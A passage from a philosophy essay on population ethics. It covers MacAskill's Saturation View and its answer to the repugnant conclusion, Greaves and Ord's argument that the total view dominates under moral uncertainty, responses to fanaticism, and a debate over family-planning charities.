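In April 2026, MacAskill proposed a way to keep most of the argument's appeal without its conclusion. *The Saturation View*, from the research organisation Forethought, is his draft of a new axiology, which he developed with Christian Tarsney. He offers it as a candidate for Parfit's Theory X and doesn't ask readers to believe it outright. He still finds the arguments for the total view fairly strong, and in *The Saturation View: responses to the comments* he explicitly declines to claim that the new view is better.

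The idea starts from a different problem, which MacAskill calls the monoculture problem. In one world, a vast number of people lead excellent lives, all very different from one another. In a second world, they all lead copies of the best of those lives. Well-being is higher and more equal in the second world, so the total and average views both favour it. The problem could become practical if people can create digital minds, because a civilisation could find the mind that yields the most well-being per unit of resources and run it over and over.

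MacAskill thinks a varied world is better than a world of copies. Few people offered an enormously long life would choose to relive its best moment forever, even if they could never get bored. Likewise, the first person to reach the South Pole achieved something that the thousandth didn't. MacAskill grants that readers who feel no loss in a world of copies have less reason to want the theory.

On the Saturation View, near-copies of existing experiences add less and less value. His simplest illustration is a three-by-three grid in which each cell is a type of experience. The central cell is for barely good experiences, with well-being below 0.01. The other eight are for better ones. A good experience spreads its well-being equally over its own cell and all the cells that touch it, including diagonally, while a barely good one affects only the centre. A cell that has received x units of well-being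 is worth

x / (x + 1),

so one unit makes it worth 0.5, three make it worth 0.75, and no amount makes it worth 1. The value of the world is the sum over the nine cells. Bad experiences work the same way on a separate count, which is then subtracted.

An experience in the middle of a side touches five other cells, so copies of it can affect at most six cells. The table shows the value of different amounts of well-being when people distribute them in different ways.

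| Total well-being | Shared among the eight good types | Copies of one good type | Barely good experiences |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 0.099 | 0.098 | 0.091 |
| 6 | 3.49 | 3.00 | 0.86 |
| 60 | 7.71 | 5.45 | 0.98 |
| 600 | 8.85 | 5.94 | 0.998 |
| Ceiling | 9 | 6 | 1 |

In the top row, value is close to the sum of well-being, as on the total view. Further down, variety matters more and more, and the total value of barely good experiences never reaches 1, even if there are 10^100 of them. A good, varied world worth 8.85 is therefore better than any Z.

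### Where the mere addition argument stops

MacAskill keeps transitivity and restricts the other two premises. He limits dominance addition to cases where the original experiences keep their types when their well-being rises, and non-anti-egalitarianism to cases where equalising well-being doesn't change any experience's type.

With these restrictions, adding a huge number of barely good experiences to an excellent world still makes it slightly better, because they occupy the central cell. The argument's next step would be to spread well-being equally, so that every experience is barely good. But in the grid, all experiences at that level belong to the central cell, so equalising would empty the other eight. The restricted premise doesn't cover this step, so the argument doesn't reach the repugnant conclusion.

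MacAskill thinks people accepted the original premises because they weren't thinking about variety. He points out that Parfit's world of muzak and potatoes is very monotonous.

The argument stops only because barely good experiences can't cover much of the grid. MacAskill calls this assumption low-welfare confinement and acknowledges choosing it partly for its results. One of his defences is that the map of types is meant to express considered moral judgements, including the judgement that Z is repugnant. This defence won't persuade anyone who, like MacAskill in 2022, is inclined to accept Z. But his proposal does show that one can reject the repugnant conclusion and still keep restricted forms of the premises, which Alexander, for example, didn't manage.

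His other, more independent defence is that there may be more kinds of very good experience than of barely good ones, since a bike ride can be barely pleasant but a flash of creative insight or a sense of the sublime can't. Cosmos Institute's *Optimization and its Discontents* (2026) objects to the whole attempt to map good experiences, arguing that a theorist can't know in advance which ways of living will be worthwhile. It argues that people find this out by trying them, and that variety is valuable because it lets them do so. MacAskill agrees that variety helps people learn, but he thinks a world of copies would be worse even after nothing was left to discover.

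### Mixed lives and cheap suffering

The second defence works for experiences but not for whole lives. A "rollercoaster" life contains great joys and terrible suffering that nearly cancel out, so it can include every type of experience and still be barely worth living. A reader of Forethought's newsletter objected that enough of these lives would be better than a billion marvellous ones.

The grid shows how this could happen. Suppose the joys in these lives cover all eight good types, while the suffering is always of one corner type, which affects only four cells. As the number of lives grows, the value of the world approaches 9 − 4 = 5, far above what barely good experiences can reach. In the full theory, one type covers only a tiny part of the map, so such a world could come close to the maximum.

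MacAskill accepts this version of the repugnant conclusion and says it doesn't seem repugnant to him. He is commissioning research on whether other people agree. He could avoid it by applying the theory to whole lives and denying that rollercoaster lives are varied in the relevant sense. But then it could be better to give a smaller benefit to someone with an unusual life than a larger one to someone worse off whose life resembles many others.

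The objection MacAskill considers strongest concerns suffering. Suppose a world contains 4,000 units of suffering of a single corner type and nothing else. Each of the four affected cells receives 1,000 units, so the world is worth about −3.996. Doubling the suffering lowers this value by only 0.002, while adding one barely good experience with a well-being of 0.005 raises it by almost 0.005. Doing both therefore makes the world better, even though it adds 4,000 units of suffering and only one faint pleasure.

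He could avoid this by letting suffering add up without limit. But then enough lives just below zero would outweigh any number of blissful ones, and a minuscule chance of enough suffering would outweigh a nearly certain utopia. MacAskill replies that any theory with a limit on how bad things can get has a similar problem when combined with expected value. He would also set the limit so high that additional suffering counts for little only among astronomical numbers of near-copies, but in such a world the theory would still count an enormous amount of additional agony as almost nothing.

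The philosopher Elliott Thornley objects to valuing variety at all, because moving from the world of copies to the varied world requires making some people worse off and benefits nobody. MacAskill replies that the claim is about the pattern of value in the world, and that Thornley's principle would also rule out any value in art or nature beyond what they do for people. *The Reified Referent* (2026), an Effective Altruism Forum post on this exchange, holds that a change cannot improve the world unless some individual gains from it. If existing is never better for a person than not existing, as Plant holds, this principle also counts against the total view, because creating happy people then benefits nobody. Thornley's objection is narrower, since it concerns people who exist in both worlds, and it poses no problem for the total view.

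### A ceiling on the value of the future

The full theory's map has far more than nine cells. MacAskill wants value to grow almost in proportion to well-being until there are very many similar experiences, so a second copy of a blissful life would be worth nearly as much as the first. For small or varied populations, the Saturation View therefore gives roughly the same answers as the total view.

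This makes the Saturation View's ceiling very different from the one on the variable-value view, where the people who have already lived could have used up most of the value that population size can add. On the Saturation View, they could have used up only the value of the types of experience they had, and they very likely haven't used up all of that.

The higher the ceiling, the less it reduces the longtermist estimates. If it equalled the value of 10^15 ordinary lives, the 10^24 future lives in Greaves and MacAskill's main estimate would be worth at most that much, and asteroid detection would save the equivalent of at most 0.0003 lives per $100, far fewer than bednets. On their other assumptions, AI safety could still save up to 1,000 per $100. But MacAskill thinks that getting near the ceiling would take trillions of trillions of different forms of life or experience, which is 10^24 or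 more. If so, their main estimate might change little, provided the lives are varied enough. Bostrom's 10^38 simulated minds per century would lose most of their value if they were near-copies of one another.

A ceiling on value also limits how much a tiny chance of a huge benefit can count. Hyde complains that, by MacAskill's reasoning in 2022, a 0.0001 percent chance of a benefit that lasts a trillion years is worth as much as a guaranteed benefit that lasts a million years. On the Saturation View, if a guaranteed outcome has a thousandth of the maximum value, no gamble with less than a one-in-a-thousand chance of success can be better, assuming that failure leaves nothing of value.

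The theory gives strange results if the universe is infinite. Distant civilisations might then already have had every type of experience infinitely many times, in which case nothing anyone did here would make a difference. Forethought acknowledges in its draft that we may live in such a universe. MacAskill leans towards a version of the theory in which one more happy life still makes an infinitesimal improvement.

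If the universe isn't already saturated, the theory implies that survival alone secures much less of the possible value than the total view suggests. In MacAskill's example, a future full of joyful and very different human lives, but with no AI minds or other alien-like forms of life, might achieve only a small fraction of what is possible.

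## What to do when unsure which population view is right

MacAskill offers the Saturation View as a candidate but does not claim that it is better than the total view. Most people who study population ethics are just as unsure, because every axiology they know has some implication they find hard to accept. They still have to decide how much to spend on preventing extinction. In *Moral Uncertainty About Population Axiology*, Greaves and Ord (2017) argue that even a small credence (degree of belief) in the total view can determine what an unsure person should choose when enough future lives are at stake.

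### Averaging over moral theories

Greaves and Ord think the rule of following whichever theory seems most likely goes wrong when there are many theories. Someone with only 10 percent credence in their favourite theory may choose an option that they are 90 percent sure is much worse than another. The rule also gives them no reason to find out what the other theories imply.

If people follow the theory they find most likely, their choice depends on how they count theories. Suppose someone has 40 percent credence in the total view, 30 percent in the average view and 30 percent in a person-affecting view. They would follow the total view. But if they count versions of the total view based on pleasure and on satisfied desires as two theories, with 20 percent credence in each, both are less likely than either of the other views.

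Greaves and Ord prefer to rank options by expected moral value, which is the value of an option averaged over moral theories, each weighted by one's credence in it. People already treat uncertainty about facts this way. The chance that someone will steal an unlocked bicycle on a given day may be under 5 percent, but people lock their bicycles because locking a bicycle is a much smaller burden than losing it. Similarly, a theory in which one has low credence can determine which option ranks highest if much more is at stake on that theory than on its rivals.

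### Two theories on one scale

Taking an average requires measuring value on both theories in the same units. Greaves and Ord use two small populations to show the problem.

| Population | People | Average well-being | Total well-being |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 4 | 50 | 200 |
| B | 16 | 25 | 400 |

Someone with 50 percent credence in each of the total and average views might calculate the advantage of B over A as

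0.5 × (400 − 200) + 0.5 × (25 − 50) = 87.5.

So B is better. But the average view can equally give A a value of 50 million and B 25 million, because this changes neither its ranking of outcomes nor the ratios between differences in value. The second term then becomes −12.5 million, which makes A better. If there is no right way to choose the units, expected moral value gives no answer.

One way to compare values across two theories is a content-based comparison, which finds something the theories agree on and gives it the same value on both. For example, the total view and a view that counts only existing people both imply that making an existing person happier is good, so one can give a unit of that person's well-being the same value on both views. A structural comparison instead rescales the theories' values to have the same range or variance, regardless of the theories' content.

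A third approach is to suppose that all theories already use one absolute scale. Multiplying the average view's values by a million then gives a different theory, and one can have very low credence in it. But someone might reasonably be unsure which scale is right. MacAskill warns in *Practical Ethics Given Moral Uncertainty* (2019) that practical conclusions depend on the choice of scale. He finds it fairly plausible that someone unsure between two scales should mostly follow the one with higher stakes, but worries about doing so when their credence in it is very small.

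### How the total view comes to dominate

Suppose N people have a well-being of 100, and someone can add one person at 10 without affecting anyone else. On the total view, this is an improvement of 10. On the average view it is a loss of 90 / (N + 1), because the newcomer is 90 below the average. With 1 percent credence in the total view, 99 percent in the average view and their units equated, adding the person has the higher expected moral value when

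0.01 × 10 > 0.99 × 90 / (N + 1),

which is true once N + 1 exceeds 891.

| People already there | Expected gain from the total view | Expected loss from the average view |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 0.1 | 0.88 |
| 890 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 10,000 | 0.1 | 0.009 |

Multiplying the average view's values by a million would only raise the threshold to 891 million. Greaves and Ord conclude that, on any scale that does not vary with population size, the total view prevails once the population is large enough.

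That condition matters because someone might want a one-unit gain for one existing person to count equally on both views. Such a gain raises the average by only 1/N, so they would have to multiply the average view's values by N. Adding the person at 10 would then be a loss of nearly 90 on the average view however large N was, and with 99 percent credence in that view, they would never add her. Even on this scale, the total view would still outweigh the average view if enough people were added to a fixed existing population, because the gain on the total view would keep growing while the loss on the average view would approach a limit.

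This is why Greaves and Ord reach the same result for extinction and for settling other planets. In their model, present people can live slightly better by taking a risk of extinction, or by not paying for expensive settlement missions. A person-affecting view that counts only existing people favours both choices, but only by the amount those people would gain. On the total view, the loss from both choices grows with the number of people who would never live. If that number is large enough, the loss outweighs the gain even when one's credence in the total view is very low, as long as it isn't zero.

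A rival view can escape this only if the value it places on the opposite choice also grows without limit as the population grows. Even that may not be enough, since a loss that grew with the logarithm of population would eventually be outweighed by a gain that grew in proportion to population. Greaves and Ord mention a "Reverse Total View", on which the value of every outcome is minus its total well-being, that would escape but that nobody believes. Critical-level views are the only serious exception they know of.

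However, they leave out theories on which some outcomes are not comparable, so their result doesn't cover the version of neutrality that Broome and Mogensen studied.

### 70 trillion future lives

To see whether this could happen in practice, Greaves and Ord suppose that humanity can expect to last another million years, with 7 billion people per century who each live 100 years, or 70 trillion future lives in total. In their example, if present people give up 0.1 percent of their lifetime well-being, they reduce the risk of imminent extinction by 1 in 100,000.

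The sacrifice is equivalent to losing 7 million whole lives. On the total view, it also saves 700 million future lives in expectation, for a net gain of 693 million, assuming those lives are as good as present ones. On a person-affecting view, only the loss of 7 million counts. The gain on the total view is 99 times the loss on the person-affecting view, so the sacrifice has the higher expected moral value unless one is at least 99 times as confident in the person-affecting view as in the total view.

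They consider a million years conservative, because even a 1 percent chance of surviving for a billion years would add 10 million years to the expected survival time. Their figure for the reduction in risk is much harder to support. If the same sacrifice reduced the risk by only one in a million, the stakes would be nine times as high, and someone dividing their credence between these two views would need at least 10 percent credence in the total view.

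In their space settlement example, 100,000 new planets each have a tenth of the Earth's population and half its quality of life for 200,000 years. Each planet produces as much well-being as 100 centuries of life on Earth, so together they produce as much as 10 million centuries. Settling them lowers the quality of life on Earth by 10 percent for one century. Dividing 10 million by 0.1 shows that the stakes are 100 million times as high on the total view.

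Greaves and Ord add that the total view would still determine the choice for any remotely reasonable credences, even if there were only ten settlements that each lasted a thousand years. This seems too strong. Those settlements would produce as much well-being as five centuries on Earth, about 50 times the well-being given up for them, so someone with 1 percent credence in the total view and 99 percent in the person-affecting view would decide against them.

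Both calculations rely on the content-based assumption that a unit of well-being for an existing person has the same value on the two theories. If the theories are compared structurally instead, the result depends on technical choices, such as whether to match their ranges or variances and over which options, and the total view may not prevail.

### The effective critical level

Critical-level views escape domination because they, too, add up value without limit. Suppose someone has 40 percent credence in the total view and 10 percent in a view with a critical level of α. The expected value of adding one life at well-being w, counting only these two views, is

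0.4 × w + 0.1 × (w − α) = 0.5 × (w − α/5).

This is the same as having 50 percent credence in a single view with a critical level of α/5. Greaves and Ord show that the same averaging works for any mixture of critical levels, so a critical-level view with a low positive level usually dominates in large populations. MacAskill reaches roughly the same conclusion in *What We Owe the Future*.

They expect most future people to have well-being above any plausible effective critical level, in which case the mixture of views still supports preventing extinction. But someone with equal credence in the total view and in a view with a critical level of 50 has an effective critical level of 25. If that person expects future people to have an average well-being of 20, a long future is bad in expectation, and the more people it contains, the harder it is for any other view to outweigh this.

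The effective level also brings back a version of the repugnant conclusion, which Greaves and Ord call the effective weak repugnant conclusion. For any population of excellent lives, some population of lives barely above the effective critical level has a higher expected moral value. If α is 10, the effective level in the example is 2. Suppose A is 10 billion people at welfare level 100, and the person's remaining 50 percent credence is in the average view, with the units equated. Slightly more than 98 trillion people at 2.01 then have a higher expected moral value than A. If the person cut their combined credence in the total and critical-level views from 50 percent to 1 percent, keeping the ratio between them, the number needed would rise by less than a million.

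Greaves and Ord admit that the word "weak" will not comfort many people, since the effective level may be very close to zero. They offer a partial explanation of why the conclusion might be acceptable even if the original repugnant conclusion is false. Most rival views rank A higher by a modest amount, whereas on the total view the larger population can be better by any amount, so following the total view avoids the larger possible mistake.

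### Insurance and Pascal's mugging

Some readers will conclude that something is wrong with expected moral value. Greaves and Ord compare the problem to Pascal's mugging, a case from Bostrom. An unarmed mugger promises to use secret powers to give his victim any finite benefit she names in return for her wallet. However unlikely she thinks he is to deliver, she can name a benefit so large that handing over the wallet has the higher expected value, yet most people think she should keep it.

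They don't think this refutes expected value in ordinary cases, since it is sensible to insure a house even if the chance of making a claim is well under 1 percent. They argue that the extinction and settlement cases are like insurance, because an honest inquirer's credence in the total and critical-level views should probably be at least 1 percent and because the recommendations in those cases are not repugnant. The effective weak repugnant conclusion is more like the mugging, since it follows from any credence above zero. They therefore hope for a change to expected value that affects only extreme cases.

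A rule that ignores tiny probabilities works for someone whose credence in the total view is one in a trillion. It works less well for someone whose credence is 1 percent. That person has the same 1 percent credence when thinking about extinction as when comparing A with 98 trillion mediocre lives, so the rule would leave both results in place. *Fanaticism Dominates Given Moral Uncertainty* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2025) gives one in a trillion as an example of a cut-off, which is far below 1 percent.

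The number of people involved doesn't separate the cases either. The settlement calculation includes about 1.4 × 10^17 settlers, over a thousand times as many people as the repugnant calculation. The clearest remaining difference is that only one result is repugnant. That may be a good reason to doubt that result, but it doesn't explain why the same method is reliable for the other. The extinction case also isn't as safe as insurance, because the expected gain and loss are equal at exactly 1 percent credence in the total view and 99 percent in the person-affecting view.

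Greaves and Ord accept that someone could reasonably reject expected moral value because of the extinction and settlement results alone. They say they have not argued against that reaction.

### Limiting the influence of unlikely theories

Later work has mostly concerned a broader rule, maximising expected choiceworthiness, which averages over the strength of every kind of moral reason, including duties and rights. One objection is that the rule is fanatical, meaning that it lets tiny probabilities of huge stakes dictate choices. MacAskill, Krister Bykvist and Ord, who defend the rule, reply that whatever solves this problem for uncertainty about facts will probably solve it for uncertainty about morality.

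One standard solution to fanaticism is to limit how much value there can be. Baker (2024), in *Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism*, doubts that this works under moral uncertainty, because a person unsure about morality will usually have some credence in a theory without a limit, such as the total view, and that theory can still dominate the others.

Baker doesn't discuss the Saturation View, but his argument seems to apply to it, because total value on that view also has an upper limit. Suppose the limit equals the value of 10^24 good lives, and someone has 99 percent credence in the Saturation View and 1 percent in the total view. If no outcome under consideration is bad overall, the total view would decide any choice in which, on that view, more than about 10^26 lives' worth of value is at stake. Bostrom's estimate for a single century is far higher. Believing in a limit would then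 let someone avoid the repugnant conclusion only if they were certain of the limit.

It is also hard to reject fanaticism outright. Tarsney (2023), in *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, argues that rejecting it in full generality conflicts with three plausible principles: betterness never runs in a circle, a minimal dominance principle holds, and for any outcome there could be a better one and a worse one. The limited change that Greaves and Ord hope for may therefore have drawbacks of its own.

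Structural comparisons can prevent one theory from dominating the others. If there are only two options, and every theory is rescaled so that the options differ in value by 1, credences alone decide, and 1 percent credence in the total view can never outweigh 99 percent credence in a rival. Baker considers this unacceptable because the amount at stake on each theory no longer matters.

Makins (2025), in *Suppositional Desires and Rational Choice Under Moral Uncertainty*, proposes averaging the strength of a person's desires instead. For each theory, the person asks how much they would want each option if that theory were true, given everything they care about, including their own interests. They then weight the answers by their credence in each theory. All the numbers measure one person's desires, so the person doesn't need to compare value across theories.

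Suppose someone has 1 percent credence in the total view and 99 percent in the person-affecting view. They might want the reduction in extinction risk, if the total view is true, only 50 times as much as they want to avoid the sacrifice, if the person-affecting view is true. They would then refuse the sacrifice, since 0.01 × 50 is less than 0.99 × 1. Makins accepts that a person whose desires match the stakes on each theory would still be subject to domination, but he finds this unproblematic because it is what they want. However, his proposal covers only how to pursue the desires one has, so it gives little help to someone who wants to know how much they should care about 70 trillion future people.

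Parliamentary and bargaining approaches treat the decision as a negotiation. In an imagined parliament, each theory has delegates in proportion to one's credence in it, and the delegates trade votes. With 1 percent credence, the total view would have one delegate in a hundred. That delegate could give up influence over other issues in return for some spending on extinction risk, but could not dictate the whole budget. A related proposal gives each theory a share of the resources from the start. The difficulty is that the outcome can depend on which decisions are negotiated together and on what happens if the delegates fail to agree.

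### Family planning

Effective altruists have argued about the same issue in a much less remote case. Many of them support charities that prevent child deaths, and some also support charities that provide contraception. In her talk *Repugnant Interventions*, Greaves points out that these aims work against each other. She imagines a couple who would have six children, three of whom would die in infancy. With both interventions, they have three children, and all three survive. Three people reach adulthood either way, so the combined effect is to prevent three short lives, which does not look like a top global priority.

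Greaves found that the usual cost-benefit calculations hide this. Estimates for malaria nets count the years of life saved but not any harm from a larger population, while estimates for family planning count the benefits of a smaller population but not the years that the people never born would have lived. The intuition of neutrality would justify this difference, but Greaves rejects that intuition for the reason Broome gave.

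The dispute became more pointed when critics applied expected moral value to particular charities, including the Maternal Health Initiative, which tested contraceptive counselling for new mothers in Ghana. Williamson (2024), in *Maternal Health Initiative is Shutting Down*, announced its closure after the pilots. A critic had estimated that the charity would need to prevent about 108 unintended pregnancies to prevent one maternal death. With 1 percent credence that a life not created is as great a loss as a death, the expected loss is equivalent to 1.08 deaths for each mother saved, so the critic concluded that the work did more harm than good.

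The calculation overstates the case even by its own figures. It assumes that 37 percent of unintended pregnancies end in abortion, which leaves at most 68 prevented births. The harm then equals the benefit at a credence of about 1.5 percent. Many of the pregnancies it counts as prevented are also only postponed. Another participant in the debate guessed that preventing one maternal death prevents ten births at most, which would raise the break-even credence to 10 percent, still low enough to worry anyone who takes the total view seriously.

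Defenders of family planning reply that the argument relies on expected moral value and on equating units of well-being across theories, and that a moral parliament could well approve family planning. They add that similar reasoning would rule out nearly all global health charities, because preventing extinction would do far more expected good. The critics see a difference between doing less good than possible and doing harm. But this difference doesn't affect where someone should give if they always choose the option with the highest expected moral value.

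The count of lives also leaves out the benefits to women of controlling when they have children, and any effect of population size on other people. Greaves thinks a believer in the total view should compare the value of a typical 60 years of life with the harm, if any, that an extra person does to everyone else over that time. She doesn't say which is larger. On the total view, family planning looks hard to justify if the value of the life is larger, and saving children from malaria looks hard to justify if the harm is larger.
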